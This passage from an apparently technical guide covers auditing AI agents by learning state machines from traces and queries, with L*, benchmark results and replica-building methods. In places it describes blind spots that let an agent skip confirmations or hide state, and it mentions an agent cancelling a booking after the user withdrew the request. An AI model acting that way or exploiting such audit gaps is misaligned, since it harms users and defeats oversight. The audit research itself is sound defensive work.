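| Pump | 400 | 20 | 360 | 13 | 0.6 s |
| Pump | 1,000 | 20 | 965 | 15 | 21.8 s |
| Pump | 1,000 | 50 | 871 | 15 | 16 s |
| Pump | 1,250 | 25 | 1,199 | 15 | 95.4 s |
| Pump | 2,500 | 50 | 2,367 | none | out of memory |
| Calculator | 100 | 5 | 96 | 24 | 0.1 s |
| Calculator | 500 | 20 | 350 | 49 | 10 h 10 min |

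The running time depended more on the number of states than on the length of the record. The calculator's 350-point tree took over ten hours, while a pump tree more than three times as large took a minute and a half.

The pump's state count stayed at 15 across three records, which is mildly encouraging. The calculator's doubled between its two records, and the true number must be far higher than 49 because the machine needs a separate state for each intermediate result. A count that levels off can still mislead, as it would with ordinary sessions of the booking assistant.

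The solver in the pump study detected the hidden state behind the two "Enter BG" screens because the record included the same key press on both, with different results. If the exploration program had pressed that key on only one of them, the smallest machine could have had a single "Enter BG" state. The paper is inconsistent about which key this was. The text names B and reports that A has similar effects in both states, but a figure caption names E and A, so anyone relying on the finding should repeat the key presses. Givens and colleagues were still investigating whether the difference between the two states could endanger patients.

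### Twelve sets of agent traces

The twelve datasets that Cho and colleagues used cover programming, web browsing, desktop and phone use, and customer service. They built a directly-follows machine from 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. Their main measure was replay fitness, the share of a trace's steps that the machine can follow, averaged over traces. It was at least 0.997 on every dataset. They also ran the other methods on the same traces:

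| Dataset | Kinds of step | Directly-follows | Alergia | k-tails, k = 1 | k-tails, k = 2 | RPNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (programming) | 24 | 25 | 35 | 75 | 333 | 59,510* |
| WebArena (websites) | 24 | 25 | 149 | 25 | 164 | 382 |
| tau2-bench (airline service) | 17 | 18 | 23 | 38 | 732 | 6,506* |
| tau2-bench (telecom service) | 42 | 43 | 75 | 211 | timed out | 63,897* |
| GUI-Odyssey (phone apps) | 6 | 7 | 24 | 70 | 803 | 21,255* |

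*Stopped after 120 seconds of merging.

The researchers' machines have only 7 to 43 states because a directly-follows machine always has one more state than there are kinds of step, and their labelling rules produced 6 to 42 kinds. The machines' small size is therefore a result of the method, not a finding about agents. The state counts were also the same across random splits of the data, but this only shows that every split contained every kind of step.

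The reported compression of up to 3,036 times relative to RPNI is no more informative. The largest RPNI counts come from runs that hit the time limit, so they measure a partly merged tree. RPNI, as von Berg and Aichernig describe it, accepts any merge that doesn't cause a conflict, and no merge can cause one when the tool-call logs have no negative examples. Given enough time, it should merge everything into one state.

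EDSM produced a machine with a single state on all ten datasets for which the researchers give its results. That state allows any step at any time, and the machine's replay fitness was a perfect 1.000. High replay fitness therefore shows only that a machine allows the recorded traces, which is also true of a machine that allows everything.

Averaging also hides rare events. Suppose 999 of 1,000 traces replay fully, and the other has ten steps, the last of which is a cancellation that the machine does not allow. The average fitness is then 0.9999, which rounds to 1.000. In Cho and colleagues' tests, replay fitness did about as well as chance at telling failed runs from successful ones. In the customer-service datasets, machines built from failed runs had the same structure as those built from successful runs and differed only in their frequencies.

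The researchers also replayed sequences that should fail, to show that their machines ruled something out. On eight datasets, the machines rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of real traces with the steps shuffled. This test is easy to pass. For example, the SWE-agent machine allows only 51 of 600 possible transitions and its traces average 87 steps, so a random sequence almost certainly includes a forbidden transition.

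Small changes to real traces are a better test. The researchers made five altered copies of each test trace for each type of change on seven datasets:

| Change to a real trace | Share rejected, by dataset |
|---|---|
| Replace one step | 77–100% |
| Insert one step | 90–100% |
| Swap two neighbouring steps | 93–100% |
| Shuffle the last 30% | 68–100% |
| Delete one step | 61–98% |

Deletions matter most to an auditor, because a skipped confirmation or identity check is a missing step. The machine rejected traces with a deleted step least often in customer service, at 61% for telecom, 77% for the airline and 80% for retail. It can also miss errors in longer-range order, because it checks only neighbouring steps. An agent that reads the fare rules after cancelling, instead of before, can pass if every neighbouring pair of steps in its trace occurred somewhere in the log.

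### How many traces are enough

Cho and colleagues also derived a number of traces that should be enough to find every transition. Suppose the true directly-follows machine has r transitions, and each appears in a randomly chosen trace with probability at least p. The chance that a given transition is missing from N independent traces is at most (1 − p)^N, which is no more than e^(−Np). The chance that at least one of the r transitions is missing is then at most r × e^(−Np). To keep this below a chosen risk δ, the log needs

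N ≥ (1/p) × ln(r/δ).

For SWE-agent, r was set at 51, p at 0.01 and δ at 0.05. The natural logarithm of r/δ, which is 1,020, is about 6.93, and dividing that by p gives a requirement of 693 traces. In measurements, dependence between real traces raised this requirement by about 11% on average.

The weak point is p, because an auditor has to assume it. The formula covers only transitions that occur in at least one trace in a hundred, and it gives no assurance about rarer ones:

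| A transition occurs in one trace out of | Chance that 693 traces miss it | Traces needed for the same guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 693 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 6,928 |
| 10,000 | 93% | 69,276 |

The SWE-agent data casts doubt on the assumption that every transition occurs in at least 1% of traces. If that were true, there would have been a 95% chance of seeing every transition by trace 693. The basic cycle of searching, editing and running code was visible after 80 traces, but new rare commands kept appearing until trace 1,200. Cho and colleagues call their bound conservative because replay fitness levels off early, but rare steps barely affect that measure.

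Their filter also weakens the guarantee, because the formula ensures that each transition occurs at least once, and the filter can delete a transition that occurred only once. If all 51 transitions had a probability of exactly 1% and never occurred twice in the same trace, it would take about 920 traces to make sure that each appeared at least twice.

The formula also assumes that future sessions resemble the recorded ones. A customer trying to get round a check may behave in ways that rarely appear in ordinary traffic, so p estimated from that traffic does not apply to them. Even a complete set of transitions would describe only which steps can directly follow each other. The booking assistant's counter depends on a longer history, which no directly-follows graph can represent.

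### One machine for four language models

A machine built from all four models' traces would replay each model's traces well even if the four behaved differently (see the first section). Cho and colleagues prove that merging keeps every branch of the observation tree as a transition, so only the filter can stop a trace used to build the machine from replaying in full.

The paper gives better evidence by comparing machines built separately for each model, which shared 80–92% of their transitions. The researchers also replayed one model's traces on a machine built from another's, and the average fitness was 0.962 for the airline, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom. These figures could have come out low, so they support the view that the tools and tasks shape much of the sequence of steps. Part of the similarity is still automatic, because the models had the same tools and the states are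 named after those tools.

The differences between models may matter more to an auditor. In the airline tasks, a machine built from one model could not follow about 4% of another model's steps, and an unusual route to a cancellation would show up in those steps. Predictors of failure also got worse when applied to other models. Given one failed and one successful run, a predictor ranked them correctly 88% of the time on the model it was trained on and 79% of the time on the others.

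All four models are now old. Three of them (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini) are from OpenAI, and the fourth is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An operator who replaces the language model should collect new traces before reusing the old state machine.

### Essential steps from a few good runs

Inferring a complete machine takes many traces, but an auditor may have only a few runs known to be correct. Sharma and colleagues use 2 to 10 such runs to find just the states that a successful run has to pass through. They merge the runs into a graph and look for dominators, a concept from compiler design. A state dominates a later one if every path from the start to the later state passes through it. Tracing dominators back from the successful endings gives the essential states.

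Suppose three correct runs of the booking assistant all contain the request, the question, the yes and the cancellation, in that order, but only two include a fare lookup. The question is then essential and the lookup is optional. A new run passes if it contains all the essential states in the right order and ends in the right state. Extra states in between are allowed. If the assistant cancels at once and ends the session, the run fails because the question is missing.

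With so few runs, the method can wrongly classify a common step as necessary. A harmless step that occurs in 80% of correct runs has a 51% chance of appearing in all three recordings. If it does, the program would mark later runs that leave it out as failed.

A more serious problem for an audit is that allowing extra states lets runs with forbidden steps pass. If the assistant cancels immediately, then asks, receives a yes and reports the cancellation again, the run passes because it contains every essential state in order. A run also passes if the assistant completes the requested cancellation properly but cancels a second booking on the way. The method detects omitted steps, so an auditor needs a separate rule to catch forbidden ones, such as any cancellation before a yes.

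The test on a software extension, in which the program sorted all 25 new runs correctly, is encouraging but small. A program with an 11% error rate would still sort 25 independent runs perfectly about one time in twenty. All 11 runs with a product bug had the same simulated fault, a missing extension. The program was less reliable at explaining failures than at detecting them. It correctly attributed 8 of the 11 product bugs and one of the three failures that the agent caused.

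## Learning by choosing the next input

An auditor who can still use the system can collect new traces to add to those on file. In the previous section's example, two more sessions would have ruled out three of the four machines that fitted the log. In active learning, a program chooses an input sequence that would settle a question the existing traces leave open, resets the system, runs the sequence and updates its model.

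### Two kinds of query

Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, L*, involves a learner and a teacher. The learner starts with only the alphabet and can send the teacher two kinds of query:

- An output query contains an input sequence, and the teacher returns the system's outputs.
- An equivalence query contains a complete model. The teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, an input sequence for which the model and the system give different outputs.

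Angluin's version handled systems that only accept or reject a sequence, and other researchers later extended it to machines with outputs. Vaandrager's 2017 review of the field, *Model Learning*, reports that the most efficient learning algorithms still use this arrangement.

If every answer is correct, L\* produces the smallest machine that behaves exactly like the system. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that the original algorithm is correct. Unlike passive learning, L\* guarantees that the machine is correct even for states that no earlier trace reached, but this guarantee depends on the equivalence query.

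### L* on the booking assistant

L* keeps the answers in a table. Each row is an input history, each column is a continuation, and each cell holds the last output when the continuation follows the history. At first the only known state is the starting state, so the learner fills in a row for the empty history and one for each single input. The row for r does not match the row for the empty history, which means that r leads to a state the model lacks. The learner adds that state, then fills in a row for each input that could follow r:

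| Inputs so far | then r | then y | then n |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | asks | nothing | nothing |
| r | asks | cancels | withdraws |
| y | asks | nothing | nothing |
| n | asks | nothing | nothing |
| r, r | asks | cancels | withdraws |
| r, y | asks | nothing | nothing |
| r, n | asks | nothing | nothing |

Every row now matches one of the first two. A table with this property is called "closed", and the learner can read a model from it. The first row is Idle, the second is Pending, and the remaining rows show where each input leads. This is the two-state machine from the first section, and the learner needed only 21 cells to find it.

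Now suppose the teacher knows about the hidden counter. It answers the equivalence query with the counterexample r, y, r, y, r, y, r. The model predicts a question after the last r, but the system cancels a booking.

The learner adds every beginning of this sequence to the table as a state, along with the inputs that could follow each one. With only three columns, the rows for r and for r, y, r, y, r are identical, so they look like the same state. But if a y and another r follow, the first history gets a question and the second gets a cancellation. One state cannot do both, so the learner adds "yr" as a new column. That column exposes another pair of histories that only looked alike, and the learner adds three more columns in the same way. The main rows of the finished table are:

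| Inputs so far | r | y | n | yr | ryr | yryr | ryryr | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | asks | nothing | nothing | asks | asks | asks | asks | Idle-0 |
| r | asks | cancels | withdraws | asks | asks | asks | asks | Pending-0 |
| ry | asks | nothing | nothing | asks | asks | asks | cancels | Idle-1 |
| ryr | asks | cancels | withdraws | asks | asks | cancels | cancels | Pending-1 |
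| ryry | asks | nothing | nothing | asks | cancels | cancels | cancels | Idle-2 |
| ryryr | asks | cancels | withdraws | cancels | cancels | cancels | cancels | Pending-2 |
| ryryry | cancels | nothing | nothing | cancels | cancels | cancels | cancels | Idle-3 |

Adding the columns raises the number of different rows from three to seven. The second model has all seven states, and the teacher confirms it.

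In the previous section, RPNI received the same revealing session as part of a fixed log and produced a five-state machine with a false cancellation. L* does better because the counterexample shows only that something is missing, and L* can run follow-up sessions to find out what.

The full table has 25 rows and seven columns, or 175 cells. Some cells share an input sequence, which leaves 143 different sequences. A session that runs a long sequence also gives the answers for every shorter sequence it starts with, so 51 sessions totaling 410 messages would be enough to fill the table.

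### How later algorithms save queries

L* wastes many queries on long counterexamples because it adds every prefix of a counterexample as a row. With three inputs, a counterexample of 1,000 messages adds about 3,000 rows. D'Souza (2020) explains in *Model Learning* that L* needs at most n equivalence queries for a machine with n states, since each counterexample reveals at least one new state. However, the size of its table grows with the square of the counterexample's length.

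Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire found that one well-chosen column can replace all those rows. In the two-state model, the history r, y leads back to the starting state, so the rest of the counterexample, r, y, r, y, r, should get the same outputs after r, y as in a fresh session. But it ends with a question in a fresh session and with a cancellation after r, y. The history r, y therefore leads to a different state from the starting one, and the column "ryryr" separates them. A binary search finds where to cut the counterexample, using about ten queries for one that is 1,000 messages long.

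For the booking assistant, this column separates Idle-0 from Idle-1 but not Idle-1 from Idle-2. Applying the same step to the counterexample again gives the column "ryr", which completes the machine. The table then has 22 rows and five columns, or 110 cells, and the searches add a few queries.

TTT, a 2014 algorithm by Malte Isberner, Falk Howar and Bernhard Steffen, builds on this idea. It replaces the table with a decision tree, so that it runs only the continuations needed to tell states apart, and it shortens continuations that are longer than necessary. For n states, k inputs and a longest counterexample of m inputs, Vaandrager gives its worst case as O(n) equivalence queries and

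O(kn² + n log m)

output queries. The first term arises because there are kn transitions, and the learner may have to compare the end of each one with up to n states. The second comes from a binary search for each of up to n counterexamples. With the booking assistant's three inputs and seven states, kn² is 147.

Two of Vaandrager's students compared combinations of learning and testing methods on a large set of protocols, control programs and circuits. L* needed on average 3.9 times as many inputs as TTT. But TTT tends to produce more intermediate models, each of which needs testing, so a fair comparison has to count the inputs used in tests as well.

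Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues (2021), in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness*, dispense with both the table and the decision tree. Their algorithm, L#, works directly on the observation tree. Two points in the tree are "apart" if the same inputs got different outputs after both, which is the conflict that blocked merges in the previous section. L# keeps a set of points that are all apart from one another and treats them as states. It then repeats these steps:

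1. If an input is untested in a known state, the learner tries it.
2. If the point that an input leads to is apart from every known state, it becomes a new state.
3. If that point could still match two known states, the learner runs a sequence that tells those two states apart, which rules out at least one of them.
4. When each such point has exactly one possible match, the learner builds a model and submits it as an equivalence query.

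*Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) gives L# the same bound on output queries as TTT.

L# also makes clear how much of a model is based on evidence. If a system is deterministic and resets cleanly, a recorded difference proves that two states are distinct, and no later trace can overturn it. An auditor can therefore report "at least seven states", but "exactly seven" still depends on the equivalence query because nothing proves that two points are the same state.

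### Testing in place of the equivalence query

No real system answers an equivalence query. A bank card, for example, responds to commands but cannot check a proposed model of its behavior. A testing program therefore runs a finite set of input sequences on the system and compares the outputs with the model's predictions. If a test fails, it serves as the counterexample. If none fails, the learner stops, but the model has not been proved correct. The later section on testing for states that the traces never reached covers how to choose these tests and what they can guarantee.

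The 21-cell table for the booking assistant was closed and contained no contradictions, so nothing in it required L* to continue. Without a test that happened to include a fourth cancellation, L* would have returned the same wrong two-state machine as the passive methods.

### A card reader, bank cards and internet security

Researchers have used these methods on commercial devices for more than a decade. One was the e.dentifier2, a hand-held card reader that customers of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO used with a bank card and a PIN for internet banking. It had a small display, a numeric keypad, and OK and Cancel buttons (Radboud University, *ABN AMRO e.dentifier2*). Chalupar, Peherstorfer and colleagues built a Lego robot to press the device's keys (*Automated Reverse Engineering using Lego®*, 2014). A small computer controlled the robot, and the learning program LearnLib chose the inputs.

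The learned machine had four states and exposed a security flaw. According to course slides from Radboud University, an unusual sequence of commands over the USB cable could bypass the OK button. The booking assistant's hidden rule also lets a rare sequence skip a confirmation. The researchers then learned a three-state machine of an updated reader, which no longer had the flaw.

Manual analysis had already revealed that flaw, so this study shows that the method can rediscover a known problem. Work on TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, is stronger evidence. Vaandrager describes how Joeri de Ruiter and Erik Poll learned models of nine TLS implementations and found new security flaws in three. The model of the Java implementation had an unexpected route to the exchange of data, besides the normal one. An attacker could use it to read and alter data that both sides believed was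 secure. After the developers released a fix, a newly learned model confirmed that the route was gone.

*Formal models of bank cards for free*, by Aarts, de Ruiter and Poll, gives the most detail about the work involved. They connected LearnLib to Dutch, German, Swedish and British bank cards through an ordinary card reader. A mapper of just over 300 lines of code translated 15 abstract inputs into card commands. LearnLib used 855 to 1,695 output queries per card and produced models with four to eight states, building each final model in less than 20 minutes. The researchers replaced the equivalence query with 1,000 random sequences of 10 to 50 commands, then checked the results with a more systematic test method. The output query counts seem to exclude these tests, since the lowest count, 855, is less than 1,000.

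In the models of the Dutch cards' payment application, a transaction could go ahead without the card checking the PIN. This is legitimate, because the terminal can check the PIN with the bank instead. In the same cards' online-banking application, the card had to check the PIN before it would authorise anything. MasterCard's specification has a diagram with five states, but the models of the Maestro cards had six or seven, and most of the cards departed from the specification in some way. A German card still issued an approval after receiving an invalid reply from the bank. Aarts and colleagues considered this odd but found no security problem in any card.

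The study's omissions also matter for an audit. The researchers never entered a wrong PIN, because a few wrong guesses block a card and they could not reset it. The models therefore omit the card's hidden counter of wrong guesses, which is much like the booking assistant's. The researchers also lacked the banks' secret keys and could not complete one of the normal transaction routes. They warned that their method would miss a deliberate backdoor, since the learner tries only the commands in its alphabet. A model can show that no sequence of those 15 inputs skips a check, but it can't rule out some other command that does.

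### What changes with an AI agent

Lin and colleagues say that a conversational agent answers neither output queries nor equivalence queries. A bank card doesn't answer equivalence queries either, so the difference between them is in the output queries. A card gives the same coded response every time, while an agent gives a newly worded reply that someone has to label, and it may do something different on the next attempt.

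Random behaviour is a serious problem for L* because the algorithm assumes each cell is correct, so one odd reply can create a state that does not exist. If an agent departs from its usual behaviour in one message out of 50, the 410 messages needed for the booking assistant would include about eight departures, and the chance of having none would be roughly one in 4,000. The simplest remedy is to run every sequence several times and use the most common result. An average session of eight messages would go as usual about 85% of the time, so the usual result should nearly always be the most common in ten runs.

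A majority vote discards the behaviour that an auditor most wants to find. If an agent skips the confirmation in 5% of sessions, the vote will give "asks for confirmation", and the finished model will show no way to skip it. There is also a 60% chance that the skip never appears in ten runs. The auditor should keep every minority result and report it next to the model. Some learning algorithms can handle noise directly, as a later section explains.

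Irreversible actions are harder to work around. Running the 51 sessions on the live booking assistant would cancel 170 bookings. Leaving out the input y would avoid nearly all the harm, but it would also remove the confirmation step from the model, just as leaving out wrong PINs removed the card's counter. For actions like these, the auditor needs a test environment or has to accept a model that does not cover them.

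Resets also need more care. The survey *Model Learning* (Ali, Sun and Zhao, 2019) explains that the learner must reset the system after every query so that no query affects another. Even bank cards don't fully reset, because each card keeps a running count of its transactions across sessions. The researchers could read the Visa card's counter, so their mapper stored its value and reported only how much it had changed. An outsider usually can't read an agent's memory or a customer's account history.

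Suppose the booking assistant counted cancellations per customer instead of per session. The first sessions would look normal, but after the third cancellation every request from that test account would lead to an immediate cancellation, even the first in a new session. The results would then depend on the order of the queries. Many learning programs store earlier answers to avoid repeating queries, so they might never detect that the answer to a plain r had changed. Rerunning one short sequence at regular intervals takes few queries and can reveal the problem. If its outputs change, either the resets are incomplete or the system itself has changed, and the table mixes results from different conditions.

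### A query budget

Sharma and colleagues reject active learning for agents. They argue that querying is expensive and slow, and that nobody can query an agent thousands of times while it works on production interfaces. This argument is convincing for a live system, especially when queries can cancel real bookings, but it is weaker for a sandbox, which is a copy of the agent connected to fake accounts and data.

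The budget below for the booking assistant is based on illustrative figures, which an auditor should replace with measured ones. Each message costs two cents, including language model fees, and takes ten seconds. Up to 20 copies of the sandbox can run at once.

| Step | Sessions | Messages | Cost | Time with one copy | Time with 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the table, ten runs per sequence | 510 | 4,100 | $82 | 11 hours | 34 minutes |
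| Run 1,000 random tests, as for the bank cards | 1,000 | about 30,000 | $600 | 83 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Total | 1,510 | about 34,100 | $682 | 95 hours | 4.7 hours |

On these assumptions, thousands of queries cost less than paying an auditor for a day. Most of the money goes to testing the model, even though the budget allows only one run per test. The first row also assumes that the learner never spends a session on a sequence that a later session will contain, so in practice it would need somewhat more sessions.

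Expense and running time rise quickly for larger agents. With 20 inputs and 50 states, kn² is 50,000 sequences. Running each one ten times, at ten messages per session, would take five million messages, cost $100,000 and occupy 20 sandboxes for about a month, before any testing. With five inputs and ten states, the same calculation gives 50,000 messages, $1,000 and about seven hours. An auditor should therefore start from a narrow question, such as whether a customer can cancel without confirming, and include only the inputs relevant to it.

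Three techniques can lower the cost further:

- Separate copies of the sandbox can run queries in parallel, which saves time but not messages.
- If the operator can save and restore a session, the learner can try several next inputs from the same point without repeating the conversation before it. Vaandrager cites an experiment with ordinary software in which this made learning 1.7 times faster. With an agent it has the added benefit of fixing the earlier replies, so the auditor can see how much the next reply varies on its own.
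- Some errors are permanent, for example when an agent ends a session and refuses all further messages. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) describes versions of L# that use this knowledge to save queries.

An auditor can use LearnLib, which is free, instead of writing a learning program. *Learnlib 10 Years Later* (2025) describes its current version, which has newer algorithms and interchangeable parts. Most of the work is building the mapper and the sandbox.

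A model learned in a sandbox may not match the live agent. If the operator has switched off a fraud check in the sandbox, or if every test account is new, the model will omit whatever depends on the fraud check or on an old account. The auditor can compare the sandbox with the live agent by running a few sequences on the live agent that should be harmless, such as making a request and then withdrawing it. Even these carry some risk, since an agent may carry out a cancellation after the user has withdrawn the request, as the airline agent in the first section did. An outside auditor may not get a sandbox, and then the objection from Sharma and colleagues still applies.

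### Language models as the learner

An auditor could also give a language model access to the system and ask it to work out the rules. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* on three kinds of black box: short programs that process lists of numbers, rules that generate strings of letters, and an equation from economics that ranks baskets of goods. The main model, GPT-4o, either received up to 100 randomly chosen examples or started with ten and chose up to 50 further queries itself. For the programs and the string rules, a second language model scored the first model's written explanation against the true rule.

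When given only examples, GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten. Statistical programs designed for each task continued to improve with more examples, so the additional data contained useful information. When GPT-4o chose its own queries, it kept improving on all three tasks but still did worse than the statistical programs.

GPT-4o then received the same queries and answers as a finished record, without the reasoning that had produced them, and did worse than when it had chosen the queries itself. Llama 3.3, another language model, gained little from GPT-4o's record and did better with its own queries. Part of the benefit therefore came from forming and testing hypotheses, not from better data. If the same holds for audits, a language model that reviews another auditor's traces should be able to run its own queries.

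Letting GPT-4o analyse the earlier results before it chose new queries also raised its score, from 43.4 to 50.8 on the programs and from 24.1 to 34.7 on the string rules. Choosing queries did not help on a fourth task, working out the rules of a board game. Geng and colleagues suggest that each query in this task required too many reasoning steps, since the model had to set up a board, choose a move and predict the result.

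In one failure, the black box returned the third number in a list, but GPT-4o concluded that it sorted the list first, even though the first example contradicted this. A few lines of code could have run the proposed rule on the recorded examples and caught the mistake. An auditor should run the same check on any state machine that a language model proposes.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about audits of agents. The boxes had no noise, and in the three main tasks each answer depended only on the current query, so there was no hidden state to find. The models are also well behind those available at the end of 2026, so the scores should not be taken as a measure of current models, and the comparison between observing and querying needs repeating with them. The one model in the study trained for extended reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, showed some ability to keep learning from examples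 alone but did not do significantly better overall.

It makes sense to use the language model for tasks that L* cannot do, such as phrasing a cancellation request in twenty ways or suggesting that a fourth cancellation might be treated differently. A conventional learner can then decide which histories lead to the same state, and each decision will follow from a recorded output that a reviewer can check.

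## Rebuilding an application from recordings of its use

An auditor who cannot safely send thousands of queries to a live shopping app may still be able to record people using it. Learning from these recordings is passive, but they consist of screenshots or video that nobody has divided into labelled steps. A program has to work out when the screen has stopped changing after a press, whether the new screen has appeared before, and which button led to it.

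### The coffee machine on video

Guo, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *StateLens*, set out to help blind people use touchscreens that they could not modify, such as those on coffee machines and ticket machines. Their program built a state diagram from videos filmed from a user's point of view. A phone app then used the diagram to guide a blind person's finger from button to button. The program processed each video in five steps:

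1. It found the touchscreen in the picture and cut away the background.
2. It compared the image with the screens already in the diagram, first by distinctive visual features and, if that left any doubt, by the text on the screen.
3. If nothing matched, it waited. An image became a new state only if it stayed the same for about a second. The program kept the last of these frames as its reference picture, because the first few often contained remnants of an animation.
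4. Online workers labelled the buttons on each new screen.
5. When the screen changed, the program went back to the last frame before the change, located the fingertip by skin colour, and labelled the transition with the button underneath it.

In the diagram of an office coffee machine, the opening screen has buttons for coffee drinks, gourmet drinks and hot beverages. "Coffee Drinks" leads to a screen for choosing the type of coffee, and "Back" returns to the opening screen. Later screens offer choices such as strength, and the last screen shows the machine preparing the drink.

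The one-second wait keeps animations out of the diagram, but it also drops any message that disappears sooner, such as a notice that an order has gone through.

With a fixed camera, the program found 13 of the coffee machine's 14 screens and created no duplicates. On a printer, it found only six of ten. Guo and colleagues scored the screens but not the transitions, so these results don't show how often the diagram's arrows were right. For the hand-held videos, they counted 13 screens in total for the same coffee machine, which suggests that they didn't treat a screen as missing if nobody had filmed it. They acknowledge that a diagram can only be as complete as the videos used to build it.

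The diagram has one state for each screen the program can distinguish, so it cannot represent hidden state. The program also had difficulty with visible changes as small as a flipped toggle switch.

The phone app let users order by any route through the diagram from the opening screen to a finished drink, including routes that nobody had filmed. If the machine refused to make a strong decaf but its strength screen looked the same for every drink, the diagram would still contain a route to a strong decaf.

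### Learning which screens match

Later systems learn from examples how to match screens. *Explorer* (Chaimalas, Vyšniauskas and Brostow, 2025) trained a neural network on pairs of screenshots from a single app or website, labeled by whether the two showed the same state. Some matching pairs showed the same page with its video paused at different points, to teach the network to ignore the video.

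The program compares each frame of a recording with the next. It treats a run of similar frames as a settled screen and discards the loading screens between runs. This works on a slow connection, where a program that waited a fixed time could capture a half-loaded page. The recording becomes a chain of screens joined by the user's actions. To repeat an action on another computer, the program looks for the button by its appearance and text, because its position may have changed.

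On Spotify screens, the network classified 96% of test pairs correctly, but its F1 score, which is more sensitive to errors on the rarer kind of pair, was only 0.78. Chaimalas and colleagues designed the program to ignore changes that the user did not cause. This makes sense for a ticking clock, but an auditor may need to know that a session expired while the user was reading.

Even a good matcher can confuse two screens that look alike but do different jobs. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a map app, where the page for setting up directions looks much like the page that shows the route. Newer systems therefore often have a general-purpose language model read the screenshots and describe what each step does. One of them is Trace2World, which Wang and colleagues published in October 2026.

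### One home page in two cities

Trace2World turns recordings of a phone app into a working replica that runs in a browser. The replicas are meant for training AI agents by trial and error, which requires an app that can be reset after every attempt. Building each replica took an estimated 3.6 hours and about 1,160 calls to language models.

The recordings came from people carrying out complete tasks on 50 apps, including WeChat, Taobao and Alipay. The researchers chose 1,570 of 6,541 suitable recordings, favouring variety. The recorder stored every tap with its screenshot, so the researchers did not have to locate taps by looking for fingertips.

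Each recording shows one path from one starting point, and two recordings of the same app often seem to conflict. For example, the home page may show Xi'an in one recording and Beijing in another. These could be two pages, or one page with a different city selected. Earlier systems left such questions to the program that wrote the replica's code. Trace2World settles them first, in a single model that combines all the app's recordings. In this example, it keeps one home page and makes the city a variable.

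The model is a set of rules, each of which specifies a page, a control, an action and any condition that must hold, along with the values the action changes, the page it leads to and what the user sees there. This is a compact way to write a state machine. An app with ten pages and 30 cities would need 300 states if every combination had its own, but if the city affects only the content, ten states and a variable for the city are enough.

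That "if" takes the model beyond its evidence, because it applies a rule recorded in Xi'an to Beijing as well, even if nobody pressed that button in a Beijing recording. This is the same kind of guess as state merging. If the real app asks Beijing customers for an extra identity check and no recording shows it, the model will leave the check out.

When recordings start with different values on the same page, Trace2World applies the first of these rules that fits:

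1. If the difference is visible at the start of the recordings, or the task presupposes it, the value becomes a setting that each task starts with. The city is an example.
2. If another recorded value explains the difference, the model adds a condition. A price may depend on the region, for instance.
3. If nothing recorded explains it, the conflict stays unresolved. The replica contains neither version, and tasks that depend on the answer are outside its scope.

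The replica also excludes conflicting effects of the same action unless the conflict has a recorded explanation. A majority vote cannot settle a conflict, so a rare effect can keep a common one out of the replica. This suits an audit better than the filter Cho and colleagues used, which deletes most transitions that occur only once.

Suppose we applied the method to an app with the booking assistant's hidden rule, and one recording included a fourth cancellation. The same request on the same page would lead to a question in most recordings and to an immediate cancellation in one. Trace2World could resolve this conflict only if a screen showed the number of earlier cancellations, because it accepts only conditions on values it has observed. L* would have added hidden states to explain the difference. An auditor should ask for the list of unresolved conflicts, because hidden state is one possible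 cause. The list will not include this conflict if no recording reaches a fourth cancellation.

When the recordings don't establish what a control does, the replica still shows it, but tapping it does nothing. An auditor could easily mistake this for the real control's behavior. If a search of the replica finds no route to a payment that skips confirmation, that result applies only to the part of the app the recordings support.

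### Reaching the right end through a wrong transition

After building a replica, the pipeline replays every recorded workflow in it, and a separate checker compares the result with the recording. A repair program can correct the replica's code but cannot change the model of the app. Of the 1,570 workflows, 1,171 passed on the first attempt, and the rest passed after at most three rounds of repair.

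Wang and colleagues then ran a separate test on 200 of these workflows from ten apps. A language model that did not know which method had built each replica compared its behaviour with the original recording. It made six checks:

- **Reach:** the workflow can get to its endpoint.
- **Surface:** the necessary pages and controls are there.
- **State:** the app starts in the right condition and keeps track of changes.
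- **Effect:** each action does what it did in the recording.
- **Terminal:** the final outcome is right.
- **Data:** items, prices and other values match.

Trace2World was compared with four other ways of building a replica from the same recordings. One is a coding agent with no special method. CUA-Gym first writes a plan for the app. The PhoneWorld-style method works from common screen types and the transitions between them, and the GUI-GENESIS-style method builds a separate small site for each recorded task. The last column below is the difference between the first two.

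| Method | Reached the endpoint | Passed all six checks | Reached the endpoint but failed another check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 53.6% | 16.7% | 36.9% |
| CUA-Gym | 50.4% | 19.9% | 30.5% |
| PhoneWorld-style | 57.0% | 22.4% | 34.6% |
| GUI-GENESIS-style | 94.8% | 59.8% | 35.0% |
| Trace2World | 98.0% | 91.1% | 6.9% |

The best rival scored almost as well as Trace2World on endpoints alone, but in about a third of all workflows it reached the endpoint and failed at least one of the other checks. Its weakest result was on State, at 76.6%. It builds a new site for each task, so nothing a user does in one task has to carry over to the next. An auditor needs that carry-over to find something like a cancellation counter.

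The "disable quick pay" setting from the first section shows how a replica can reach the right end in the wrong way. Assuming that a user can close the confirmation, the real Meituan app and the PhoneWorld-style replica differ as follows:

| User's actions | Setting in the real app | Setting in the replica |
|---|---|---|
| Tap "Disable" | on, with the confirmation open | off |
| Tap "Disable", then confirm | off | off |
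| Tap "Disable", then change one's mind | on | off |

A test that completes the task and checks the final value covers only the middle row, where both are off. An auditor relying on this replica would wrongly report that the app has no confirmation step. The opposite error, a confirmation step that exists only in the model, would be more dangerous, and a final-value test would miss it too. In Trace2World's replicas, 4.5% of workflows ended with the right value despite a wrong effect along the way, compared with 10.9% to 15.6% for the other four methods.

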